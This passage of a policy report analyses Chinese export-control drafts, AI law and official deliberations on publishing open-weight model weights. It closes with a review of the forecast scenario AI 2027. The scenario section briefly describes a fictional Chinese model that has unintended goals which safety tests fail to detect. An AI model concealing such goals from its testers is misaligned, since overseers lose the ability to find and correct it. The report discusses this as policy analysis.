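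ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026) nevertheless presented the press conference as good news for open models. It reported Wang as saying that China would continue to encourage the open development of AI, and followed this with download figures for Chinese open-source models. His phrase could equally have meant openness to trade and international cooperation. Another of his remarks, quoted in Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对，共研安全治理标* (2026), may be more relevant. Wang said that a Chinese model had recently helped in the response to an international security incident, with good results. He did not name the model, but Chinese developers use a similar argument for open weights. They say that security teams can inspect, modify and deploy such models for defence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

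### Where open release and self-improving AI might meet

No official text appears to address whether China should publish the weights of a model that can improve itself. The latest version of TC260's framework calls for vigilance about recursive self-improvement, and *Qiushi* has warned of an intelligence explosion, while the State Council and Xi encourage open source. The two subjects may have remained separate because different offices deal with them and no Chinese company has yet forced a decision. Officials may also prefer not to commit themselves in public. Their silence is therefore poor evidence either that they would permit such a release or that they have decided to forbid one.

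An official who wanted to restrict the model could justify it with language already in national plans and leaders' speeches. The obvious choice would be Xi's demand that AI remain under human control. If the official worried instead that a foreign laboratory would keep the model under control and use it to overtake Chinese companies, the language of national competition would fit better. The 15th Five-Year Plan, as Chorzempa quotes it in the DigiChina collection, refers to winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". An official could refuse to give a rival a better research tool on those grounds alone, without calling the model dangerous.

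## Export controls and AI law that apply to releasing weights

No Chinese law appears to forbid a company from publishing a model's weights because the model is too capable. The closest rule is a draft of 16 October 2026, in which the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including the largest and strongest models, to the export catalogue. Under the draft, a company would need an export licence before publishing such a model's weights, but would get one almost automatically. Open release could continue much as before, while officials gained advance notice of each release and an easy way to stop later ones.

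### Domestic rules on AI services

China's main rules for chatbots are the interim measures on generative AI services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in China, as summarised in a company's draft Hong Kong stock exchange listing document. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

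Publishing weights alone probably does not trigger these duties. A developer that uploads files to Hugging Face is not generating content for anyone, and the measures exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering a service to the public in China. If a Shanghai company builds a public chatbot on the downloaded model, that company has to do the assessment and the filing. Most large developers also run their own chatbots in China, so the regulator already deals with them. But the regulator is concerned with the content those services give Chinese users, which has little to do with whether a foreign laboratory could use a model to design a better one.

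The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a new article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building computing infrastructure, and improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article sets no conditions for publishing a model.

Legal scholars' drafts of a comprehensive AI law address open source more directly, but they have no legal force. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, proposed reducing or waiving liability for developers who share AI free of charge and meet certain safety conditions. This would reassure a company that feared lawsuits over what other people did with its model, but it would not stop the state from using trade law to block the export of a model it considered too valuable to send abroad.

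### What the October draft would control

CSET explains in its translation of the July 2025 version of China's export-control catalogue that companies may not export prohibited technologies "under any circumstances". Restricted technologies need an export licence. The Ministry of Commerce published proposed additions to the catalogue in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). They cover 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The proposal would prohibit exports of 14 of these and restrict exports of the other 26, Xinhua reported.

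Annex 1 of the announcement lists the technologies and their technical limits. Rong (2026) summarizes the AI entries in detail in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews. The table combines this summary with the ministry's examples.

| Group | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on core state data | Models trained on important data, and models that meet any one of three thresholds |
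| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of planning, teamwork or tool use |
| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |
| Chips | – | Designs for advanced AI chips and some memory chips |
| Computing clusters | – | Technology for linking and managing 10,000 or more AI chips |

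China's proposed export controls would cover the weights, source code and other core parts of large models, according to *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026). The catalogue excludes products made with a listed technology, so a company could still sell finished chips abroad but would need a licence to transfer the designs.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that exports of "core large models" are prohibited and exports of "important large models" are restricted. The prohibition depends on a model's training data rather than its capability. "Core data" is a legal category for information that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or other major public interests, and "important data" is a broader, less sensitive category. Yuyuan Tantian,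 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, explains in an article on ifeng that the list's data-based entries apply to models of any size. Exporting a small model trained on secret military records would therefore be prohibited, while exporting a far stronger one trained on public web pages would only be restricted.

### The three thresholds

According to Rong, a model would be restricted if it met any one of three thresholds: 10^26 or more operations in training, 2 trillion or more parameters, or a capability that ranks in the world's top ten. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) also presents the size and capability limits as alternatives. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and falls below the size limit, but Rong places it in the global top ten, which would be enough to restrict it if DeepSeek had not already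 published it.

Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Ernie 5.0 all exceed the parameter limit, but the training threshold is harder to reach. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach 10^26 operations only after about 160 trillion tokens, several times as many as developers have usually reported for large models. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add many more operations. Mixture-of-experts models such as these will usually reach the parameter limit first.

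The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. Stan relays a Bloomberg report that the ranking would consider tests of performance and safety, among others, but rankings differ and the press accounts do not say whose would count. A model's legal status could also change as newer models overtook it. A developer would need a licence to export a 1-trillion-parameter model ranked eighth in the world, but not after three newer models had passed it, unless the training threshold applied. DeepSeek's own release tiers can loosen in the same way.

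### Whether the list covers automated research

None of the detailed press accounts mentions an entry for AI that improves itself or automates AI research. The accounts do not cover all 23 items, so such an entry could exist, though it would be surprising if every journalist had missed it.

The entries for agents come closest. Rong reports that an agent would be restricted if it met any one of three standards:

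- It can plan a chain of at least 20 subtasks, divide the work with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the subtasks.
- It can coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with 85% consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes.
- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90% of the time and succeed 90% of the time when combining three or more.

A system that ran the whole research cycle would almost certainly meet the first standard and probably the others, but so would software that does much more ordinary work. If an agent completes each subtask 90% of the time, and one failure ruins the whole chain, it will finish a chain of 20 only about 12% of the time, which is far too unreliable for an automated researcher. The standards would therefore restrict many agents that help with office work as strictly as they restrict an automated researcher.

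The hacking entries might matter more. The prohibition on AI that generates and mutates malicious code is presumably aimed at specialised tools. But a general model good enough at programming to do AI research will probably also be able to write malicious code, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 already can. If officials decided that the prohibition covered such a model, they could stop its release without adding anything to the list. Applying the prohibition to every general model with this ability would be drastic, however, because it would also cover models that Chinese companies have been releasing with official approval.

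### Models already published and models still to come

News reports differ on whether the draft exempts open source. Stan writes that it does. In answers to journalists, which 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reproduces in full, the ministry says the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or an academic paper. But a company that open-sources a listed AI technology for the first time would be exporting it, a distinction that a short summary can easily miss. The company would receive an automatic licence, which the ministry says would "basically" let companies export as soon as they file.

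财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) describes the draft the same way. The confusion probably arose because the main text of the announcement mentions only the exclusion.

The difference is small in practice for a company that wants to publish next month, but larger in law. By offering a licence for open-sourcing, the ministry treats publishing weights as a technology export, even though nobody pays and the company has no particular foreign customer. Once the state has established that principle, it can change the licence terms without having to argue that it has authority over the release.

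The exclusion covers only what a company has published. Alibaba has released a text-only version of Qwen3.8-Max, so it would still need a licence to transfer the parts that process images. Rong notes that Baidu could not use the exclusion for Ernie 5.0, which it has kept closed. It is less clear how the exclusion would apply to an update. Kimi K3.1 Pro shares its base with K3, which was already public, but it has abilities that K3 lacks, so a cautious company would file again.

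### Whether a prohibited model could get the automatic licence

The ministry offers the automatic licence for open-sourcing "AI technologies" in general and does not explicitly limit it to restricted ones. But Liu Hongmei, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply for a licence to export restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones at all. The automatic licence therefore cannot authorise the release of a prohibited technology, such as a model trained on core state data.

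The exclusion for public technology removes a technology from the controls regardless of its class. If the weights of a model trained on core data were already public, other people could presumably share them freely, but the company that first published them after the rule took effect would still have broken the rule.

This prohibition probably affects few commercial models now, since their developers rely mostly on web pages, code, licensed material and data they generate themselves. That could change if the government gave AI companies access to sensitive state records to speed up their work. A company that accepted core data for its best research model would give up the right to publish the weights, even if the model was otherwise harmless.

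### One model by several routes, and its successor

Suppose the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, and a Beijing company has an unpublished model with 2.5 trillion parameters. The company trained the model on public data and wants foreign users. A year later, it has a successor of the same size that can do most of an AI researcher's tasks. The table shows what each route would require.

| Route to foreign users | The first model | The successor |
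|---|---|---|
| API, website or app | No licence | No licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence | Automatic licence |
| Installation on a customer's servers abroad | Ordinary licence | Ordinary licence |
| Publication of the weights | Automatic licence | Automatic licence, unless a prohibited entry applies |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a foreign customer uses the API, the weights stay in China, so the company needs no licence. Installing the model abroad moves the weights, but the ministry would ease the licensing process where the risk is relatively controllable, such as on the company's own overseas cloud. The company has less control over a customer's data centre, so it would most likely need an ordinary licence to install the model there.

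The draft would make it easier to publish a model's weights than to install the model for one customer. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants the first model on its own servers. Under China's regulation on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to review an application for an ordinary licence, and they check the signed contract afterwards. If the company publishes the weights instead, it gets an automatic licence and the bank can download the model. This difference may be deliberate, because the ministry says it wants to encourage open source. The difference also gives a company with a closed model a small additional reason to release the weights.

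The successor goes through the same steps as the first model. The published procedure includes no test of how much the model would help a foreign laboratory with its own research. The state could refuse the release under a prohibited entry, but in this example only the entry on malicious code seems at all relevant. If Beijing wanted to keep the successor in China, it would have to change the rules or act outside them.

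Even a ban on publishing the successor would not change the first row of the table, because a foreign laboratory could pay for API access and have the model design and run experiments without holding the weights. The company could watch for this and close the account, and the company's shortage of chips would limit how much work the laboratory could buy. But the draft would not require the company to refuse access. American officials have at times been stricter about hosted models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, PBS News reports, though it later lifted the restrictions.

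Under the second row, the ministry promises easy licensing for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and for joint research that uses foreign resources. A Chinese company that lacks chips at home could therefore move its best research model to its own data centre in, say, Malaysia and run it there on a larger scale. It would need no licence to use the model for its own research in China, because nothing would leave the country.

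Only the top-ten test could restrict a smaller successor, such as one with 600 billion parameters that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. A model that could replace most of a researcher's work would surely rank in the top ten at release. But if ten stronger models had appeared by the following year, another company could publish an equally able model without a licence, even though that model could still do most of an AI researcher's tasks. Whether that mattered would depend on whether foreign laboratories could use the stronger models.

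### Registration since October

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology on the draft list, and the duty lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It includes exports that had begun but were not yet complete. 商务部 names four situations that require registration:

- The company transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad.
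- The company licenses technology from China for use abroad.
- The owner or controller of the technology becomes a foreign person or company.
- The ministry specifically asks for registration.

Publishing weights seems to fit the second situation, since an open licence allows people everywhere to use the model. The registration form is less suitable because the company must identify the export's recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. A company that uploads weights for anyone to download cannot name its recipients and charges them nothing. Companies also have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

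On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed "open-sourcing and overseas licensing". It did not identify the technologies. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls this an approval, but the announcement describes a duty to provide information and mentions no decision by officials. The announcement is evidence that at least two leading companies considered the rule relevant to their releases, and that the state was content for the public to know the releases had gone ahead. But Yuyuan Tantian has official connections, so it had an obvious motive to choose reassuring examples and was unlikely to mention a company that ran into difficulty.

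Moonshot presumably also had to register before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, since the model is well above the draft's size limit. If so, registration did not prevent Moonshot from publishing the model on schedule.

Public comment closed on 15 November. The ministries had invited opinions on which technologies to list, the technical limits, and the proposed controls and relaxations, so any of these could differ in the final catalogue. Yuyuan Tantian reports that the AI entries had already changed between an early version and the published draft as the industry developed.

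### How an automatic licence helps the state

An automatic licence gives officials early notice of a release. Before October 2026, a ministry might have first learned about a coming release from the company's blog. The interim rule now requires companies to tell the Ministry of Commerce first, and the licence would continue that requirement once the revised catalogue is in force. If the filing described a model far better at research than its predecessors, officials could ask for test results, consult other ministries or quietly tell the company to wait. The word "basically" in the ministry's promise also leaves room for exceptions.

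China could tighten its export controls quickly by amending the catalogue. The ministries' July 2025 revision took effect on the day they published it. Officials could add an entry for systems that automate AI research, or move the strongest models from the restricted class to the prohibited one. The 2023 catalogue's grounds for prohibiting an export include national security and the public interest, which are broad enough to cover a release that would help a foreign rival.

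A less conspicuous change would be to keep the strongest models in the restricted class but stop offering automatic licences for open-sourcing them. The ordinary procedure requires a contract with a particular recipient, which a company publishing weights doesn't have. Ending automatic licences might therefore amount to a ban on publication, though officials could still truthfully call the models only restricted. Beijing could then license them to chosen partners. The ministry already promises extra help with technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

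Even without amending the catalogue, the government can restrict technologies outside it. The Foreign Trade Law has long allowed temporary bans on exporting them, with the State Council's approval. The new system would mainly help the government act in time, because a ban is useful only before the weights are public. Yuyuan Tantian similarly writes that the system will let regulators identify and cut off individual technology transfers that might endanger national security.

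The ministry, by contrast, describes the draft as routine management that leaves most AI technology free to export. The draft's treatment of open source supports that description. Its size limit covers several of the largest Chinese models, so the officials who wrote it had those models in mind, and they still chose to make publication easy. But those models trailed the best American ones, so the choice is weak evidence of how officials would treat a model that could take over AI research.

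Advance notice also depends on companies recognising that their models are on the list. A developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, keep its training below 10^26 operations and argue that it ranked eleventh in the world. If officials accepted that argument, or never heard of it, they would receive no filing before the weights were released.

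## Official deliberations and past interventions in technology exports

In mid-2026, Chinese officials asked leading AI companies about stopping foreigners from downloading their best models, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters and the *Financial Times*. The draft export rules that followed in October were much milder. Beijing has blocked or delayed transfers of other technologies it considered strategic, in one case within weeks. But most of those cases involved a foreign company that wanted to buy or hire, whereas publishing a model's weights gives them to everyone at once.

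### The meetings of mid-2026

Reuters first reported on 7 July that Chinese officials had met with companies over the previous month about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. It cited three people familiar with the discussions, and The Straits Times ran the article in full as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the planning ministry also attended. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among the companies present. None of the companies or ministries answered Reuters' questions.

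Two people told Reuters the limits under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones. Two said the scope was still unsettled and the limits might apply only to future models. Only one person said officials had talked about making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Reuters could not find out how the limits would work or whether they would take effect.

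On 21 July the *Financial Times* published a more specific account, citing two people involved in the discussions. *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips, FT reports* (2026), a Reuters summary in The Express Tribune, says the commerce ministry had asked the same three companies about limiting foreign downloads of model weights and overseas transfers of training data. The ministry had also asked whether to stop foreign firms such as TSMC from making chips designed by Chinese companies, and how to keep Western buyers from acquiring promising start-ups. Foreign customers could still have used Chinese models remotely, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is considering export controls on AI technologies*. The restrictions would therefore have mainly hurt companies that publish their best models. Neither report names DeepSeek or Moonshot among the companies consulted,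 but neither gives a complete list.

The two reports may not be independent, because the news organisations could have spoken to some of the same people. Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* account. But the newspaper correctly reported that the ministry might use the export catalogue, which the ministry did three months later, so the consultations probably took place much as described. The officials' aims are less clear. The ministry may have asked companies about curbs because it intended to adopt them, or because it wanted to know how much damage they would do. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* relays that officials had made no final decision and were weighing the companies' responses.

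Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese officials were deeply worried that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity specialists, could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. This fear may have made officials think of advanced models as weapons that a state should keep to itself. It does not lead directly to the reported proposals, because restricting downloads of Chinese models would not protect Chinese networks from an American one. In *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy, said that Beijing might come to consider open models with similar abilities too dangerous to release. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, instead called for China to develop its own Mythos.

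Neither report mentions models that automate AI research. The worries they describe are about hacking, theft, foreign takeovers and control of advanced technology in general.

Reuters also found a more detailed proposal from outside the ministries, in a summary published by an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source AI tools and security reviews for more advanced technology. Under the proposal, developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models at all, or could do so only within China. A model able to replace AI researchers would easily fit into that top tier. The experts were giving advice, and publication in a court journal does not make their proposal government policy.

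### What survived in the October draft

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentions the July meetings in its report on the October draft. The table compares the reported ideas with the draft and the ministry's explanation of it.

| Idea reported in July | October draft |
|---|---|
| Limit foreign downloads of weights | Automatic licence for open-sourcing |
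| Limit overseas access to the best models | No control on access through an API, website or app |
| Perhaps cover only future models | Exemption for technology already public |
| Limit overseas transfers of training data | Controls on models trained on sensitive data |
| Stop foreign production of Chinese-designed chips | Control on exporting designs, with an automatic licence for manufacture abroad |
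| Control foreign takeovers | Registration when a technology's owner or controller becomes foreign |
| Punish leaks under the national security law | Absent |
| Restrict who may fund start-ups | Absent |

The ministry therefore took up most of the subjects but treated open weights much more leniently than it had reportedly discussed. The companies may have persuaded it that they would lose too many foreign users under a ban. Xi may also have influenced the result, since he publicly encouraged open source on 17 July, between the two news reports. Or the officials may never have been serious about a ban. The public evidence does not strongly favour any of these explanations.

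The discussions did not stop companies from releasing models in the meantime. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 six days after the *Financial Times* report. Alibaba and Z.ai had both taken part in the meetings. In August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, while Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety tests. The meetings could have made Z.ai more cautious, but there is no public evidence that an official asked it to wait.

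### Four earlier interventions

Beijing has acted on strategic technology in several ways, from published export rules to unpublished limits on what individuals may do.

| Case | Trigger | Instrument | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, 2020 | American pressure to sell TikTok | Restricted entry in the export catalogue | 22 days after the first American order | No outright sale, and a licensing deal in 2026 |
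| Rare-earth magnet technology, 2023 | No single sale | Prohibited entry in the export catalogue | About a year from proposal to ban | Export prohibited |
| Manus, 2026 | Meta's $2 billion purchase | Order from the planning ministry | About four months | Meta told to unwind the purchase |
| Travel by AI staff, 2026 | None announced | Official approval for trips abroad | Unknown | Reported to be in force |

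On 6 August 2020, President Trump threatened to ban TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold its American business. On 28 August, China's commerce and science ministries added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue's restricted list. They did not name TikTok, but ByteDance now needed a licence to transfer the app's algorithm to a foreign buyer. The ministries had already been working on a wider revision of the catalogue, so the 22-day gap does not show how quickly they could write a rule from scratch.

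The ministries' restriction on exporting the algorithm gave Beijing a say in the terms of a deal for more than five years. Because they had not prohibited the export, Beijing could later agree to one. In January 2026, a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over much of TikTok's American business. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the venture and licensed the algorithm to it.

In December 2022 the ministries proposed banning exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets, though no particular buyer was involved. China makes most of the world's supply of these magnets, which go into electric motors, wind turbines and weapons. The ministries adopted the ban a year later, citing national security, but it also made it harder for other countries to build a competing industry. They took a similar step on batteries in July 2025, about six months after proposing it. According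 to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, they added some battery-cathode, lithium and gallium technologies to the catalogue and removed traditional Chinese architectural techniques.

If the October 2026 draft took six months to a year to become final, the new catalogue would appear between about April and October 2027. Several generations of models could come out before then, while only the registration duty was in force.

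The state can act much faster than this. In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced further controls on rare-earth technology that took effect the same day, using its separate system for goods and technology with military uses. After Xi and Trump met at the end of that month, it suspended the controls for a year. Beijing was evidently willing to use a technology control as a bargaining chip, so a future control on weights might also be temporary.

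The commerce ministry calls such revisions routine and says the latest one targets no country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). But revisions have become more frequent. The ministries first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to CGTN (2025). The 2020 revision, made during the TikTok dispute, was the first in twelve years, while the October 2026 draft came only fifteen months after the 2025 revision.

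The founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved the company to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced at the end of that year that it was buying Manus. In April 2026, China's planning ministry ordered Meta to unwind the acquisition. Sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities were also investigating whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law.

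Moving to Singapore did not protect Manus, so a Chinese developer probably could not escape a ban on publishing weights by moving its headquarters. In early June, officials extended their powers beyond Manus by issuing broad new rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The registration requirement in the Ministry of Commerce's October announcement would also cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus.

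The travel limits are the least well documented of the four cases. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cites unnamed people saying that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026) reports that officials choose whom to restrict based on each person's importance to national priorities, not just job title. That article relies on the same Bloomberg report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026).

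### How well these cases fit the publication of weights

In all four cases, officials tried to keep knowledge developed in China out of foreign hands, without needing proof that anyone would misuse it. They had several tools, including trade law, investment review and direct control over people. This supports Webster's view that Beijing could stop a release if it wanted to. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would want to, because selling a company and publishing its model have different effects.

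Officials could consistently oppose Meta's purchase of Manus in April and allow Moonshot to release Kimi K3 in July. China stood to lose a company, its future income and the work of its staff in the Manus sale. Moonshot, by contrast, kept its engineers, its customers and its own copy of the weights when it published K3. Other Chinese companies could also download the model, which they could not have done with technology that Meta had bought for itself.

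Officials would also have to object before a release, as they did with TikTok's algorithm, because nobody can return published weights. The planning ministry took about four months to order Meta's purchase of Manus undone, and Meta could still return the company, though not whatever its engineers had learned.

The rare-earth ban is the closest comparison for a model that could automate AI research. The ban applies to every foreign recipient and protects techniques that others could use to catch up with China, and publishing such a model could also help them catch up. The comparison would be much stronger if a Chinese company took the lead in AI, because China dominates rare-earth processing but its AI models trail the best American ones.

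Beijing also acts where China is not ahead. Manus's agent relied partly on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, and American companies had strong agents of their own. Officials may have cared less about the product than about discouraging other founders from moving abroad and selling to American companies.

If Bloomberg's report is right, DeepSeek's researchers need permission to travel even though anyone abroad can download their models. Officials apparently think the researchers know valuable things that a foreigner cannot get from the weights. The distinction between what the researchers know and what the weights contain would be harder to maintain for a model that could do much of the researchers' work, because its weights would contain some of the skill the travel limits protect. An official who wanted to restrict such a model could reasonably argue that publishing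 it was like letting the research team work for a foreign laboratory.

Beijing intervened in all four of these cases, so they cannot show how often it intervenes. Many Chinese open releases, from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, went ahead without any visible objection. Private warnings may also have led companies to delay or abandon releases, and outsiders would be unlikely to learn of them.

### Talks with the United States

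No public evidence shows that open weights were on the agenda of the US–China talks on AI in 2026. The two governments had already agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne reports that in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and an incident channel. According to PBS News, the channel is for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Neither account mentions open models, though officials could have discussed them privately.

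A notification channel would be useful after an incident. If criminals used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American power grid, the Chinese government could use the channel to deny involvement and share what it knew about the model, which might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But publishing a model is not in itself an incident, and nothing reported about the channel would require China to warn the United States before a release.

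Chinese officials have a reason to raise the subject of open-weight releases. In October the commerce ministry cited the "improper proliferation" of technology as one of the risks its export controls should prevent, according to Xinhua. Publishing a model's weights spreads it more widely than selling it could. If China and the United States agreed to limit the spread of the most dangerous models, they would have to decide whether companies could still publish the weights. China might want something in return for giving up its open releases, such as easier access to American chips.

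## How scenario forecasts depict Chinese release decisions

Some forecasters have written detailed fictional histories that continue past the point where AI takes over AI research. The best known is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In their story, the Chinese state takes over the country's AI research in mid-2026, and nobody in China considers publishing the resulting weights. In the group's 2026 sequel, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, China and the United States make their AI research public but keep the strongest models in guarded data centres. Neither work is good evidence of what Beijing would choose, but based on the numbers in *AI 2027*, it might have a reason to keep a model secret even while it was behind.

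Writing a scenario can show whether assumptions fit together, because the writer has to explain what each government and company does next. Adding detail makes the scenario easier to examine but less likely to come true as a whole. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote their scenario one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They describe it as their best guess, but only one of many possible futures.

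### What DeepCent does with its weights

The story has two main companies, both fictional. OpenBrain, in the United States, is the world leader in AI, and DeepCent is the leader in China. The story mentions open weights only once. In early 2026, several public models, one of them open-weight, match OpenBrain's previous model, Agent-0. The story does not name the open-weight model's developer or country. OpenBrain responds by releasing a better model, Agent-1, through its own service.

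After that, weights matter in the scenario mainly because they can be stolen. Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a copy would speed up Chinese research by nearly as much. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. China's leader then begins to nationalise AI research. Companies have to share their findings with one another, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. They gradually move to a heavily guarded complex beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The state would now decide whether to release any weights, but the scenario does not discuss that decision.

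In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The model can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain had kept it from the public, partly because of its dangers and partly to concentrate on its own research. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind. Its AI makes algorithmic progress ten times as fast as people could alone, a speed OpenBrain reached in June. OpenBrain's AI is now 25 times as fast as people alone. At those speeds, two months bring as much progress as people would make in 20 to 50 months, so even a short lag means a very large difference in ability.

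The story then splits into two endings. In the slowdown ending, which AI Futures Project wrote as a more hopeful alternative, the Chinese government makes one decision about sharing weights. In June 2028, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2, China's latest model, probably has goals its makers did not intend, and they offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run American-designed tests themselves, but the tests fail to detect the problem.

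The request is for a private inspection, not publication, but if American experts could have found the problem in the weights, publishing them would also have let those experts look. In the story, China's refusal therefore reduces safety, and its leaders accept this because they distrust the United States.

### Why secrecy could make sense in the story

AI 2027 gives no reason why DeepCent never publishes its model weights. DeepCent is behind and short of chips, and in theory releasing weights is usually most attractive to a company in that position. However, the scenario's figures suggest a reason for secrecy.

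If DeepCent had published its stolen copy of Agent-2 in March 2027, OpenBrain would have gained nothing, since it already had the model and was building Agent-3. The main beneficiaries would have been the other American companies, which in the story don't approach Agent-2's level until July. They would have gained a research tool about four months early, and by August they hold about 50% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 10% for China. The release might have reduced OpenBrain's lead over its American competitors, but China would probably have fallen further behind the American industry as a whole.

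This reasoning applies only if the American companies don't already have an equally good model. They had one when Moonshot published Kimi K3, so Beijing could allow K3 and forbid a later model without changing its view of openness.

The story also contains a safety reason for secrecy. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, but only on its own servers. Outside testers find that, after further training on biological weapons data, it can give amateurs detailed instructions for making one. The American government thinks terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. A Chinese model with the same ability would also threaten China, so Beijing would have reason not to release it even if it had no interest in the race.

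Kokotajlo and his co-authors do not apply either argument to a Chinese release. Their story shows that Chinese secrecy is consistent with their other assumptions but gives no estimate of how likely that secrecy is.

### Checking the predictions against events

The story's predictions about China for 2026 were fairly accurate on technology and mostly wrong on politics.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
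|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches OpenBrain's late-2025 public model | Early 2026 | Roughly right. Kimi K2.6 reached the level of late-2025 closed models in April |
| China's leading developer is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | Roughly right. Most estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months |
| The Chinese state begins to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
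| The best Chinese researchers join one collective | By mid-2027 | Not yet due, but the companies still compete |
| China steals the weights of the best American model | February 2027 | Not yet due |

The scenario may be late rather than wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026 after a preliminary look at newer data. In mid-2025, the best score on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast.

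If political events in China ran late by the same proportion, nationalisation would begin between about December 2026 and March 2027. There is little reason to expect this, because Chinese AI companies have been selling shares to private investors and the state has mostly used lighter controls, such as requiring approval for researchers' foreign travel.

In the scenario, DeepCent goes almost directly from private company to part of a state project. The scenario leaves out arrangements like the one in the October 2026 export draft, whose automatic licence would let the state easily stop a release while the companies remained independent and kept publishing.

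China has also responded to the chip shortage differently from the leadership in the story, which concentrates its scarce chips in one place. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that China, recognising the limits that American export controls impose, has focused on spreading cheap open-weight models that are close to the frontier. Stanford HAI, a research institute, calls these models "unavoidable" in global competition.

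Chinese developers already learn from one another's published models and papers, which achieves some of the sharing that the fictional state forces on its companies. The difference is that foreigners can also read the papers and download the models. If Beijing decided that foreign access did too much harm, it could set up a closed sharing arrangement among Chinese companies without merging them, which would preserve much of the domestic benefit.

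### The argument over missing open models

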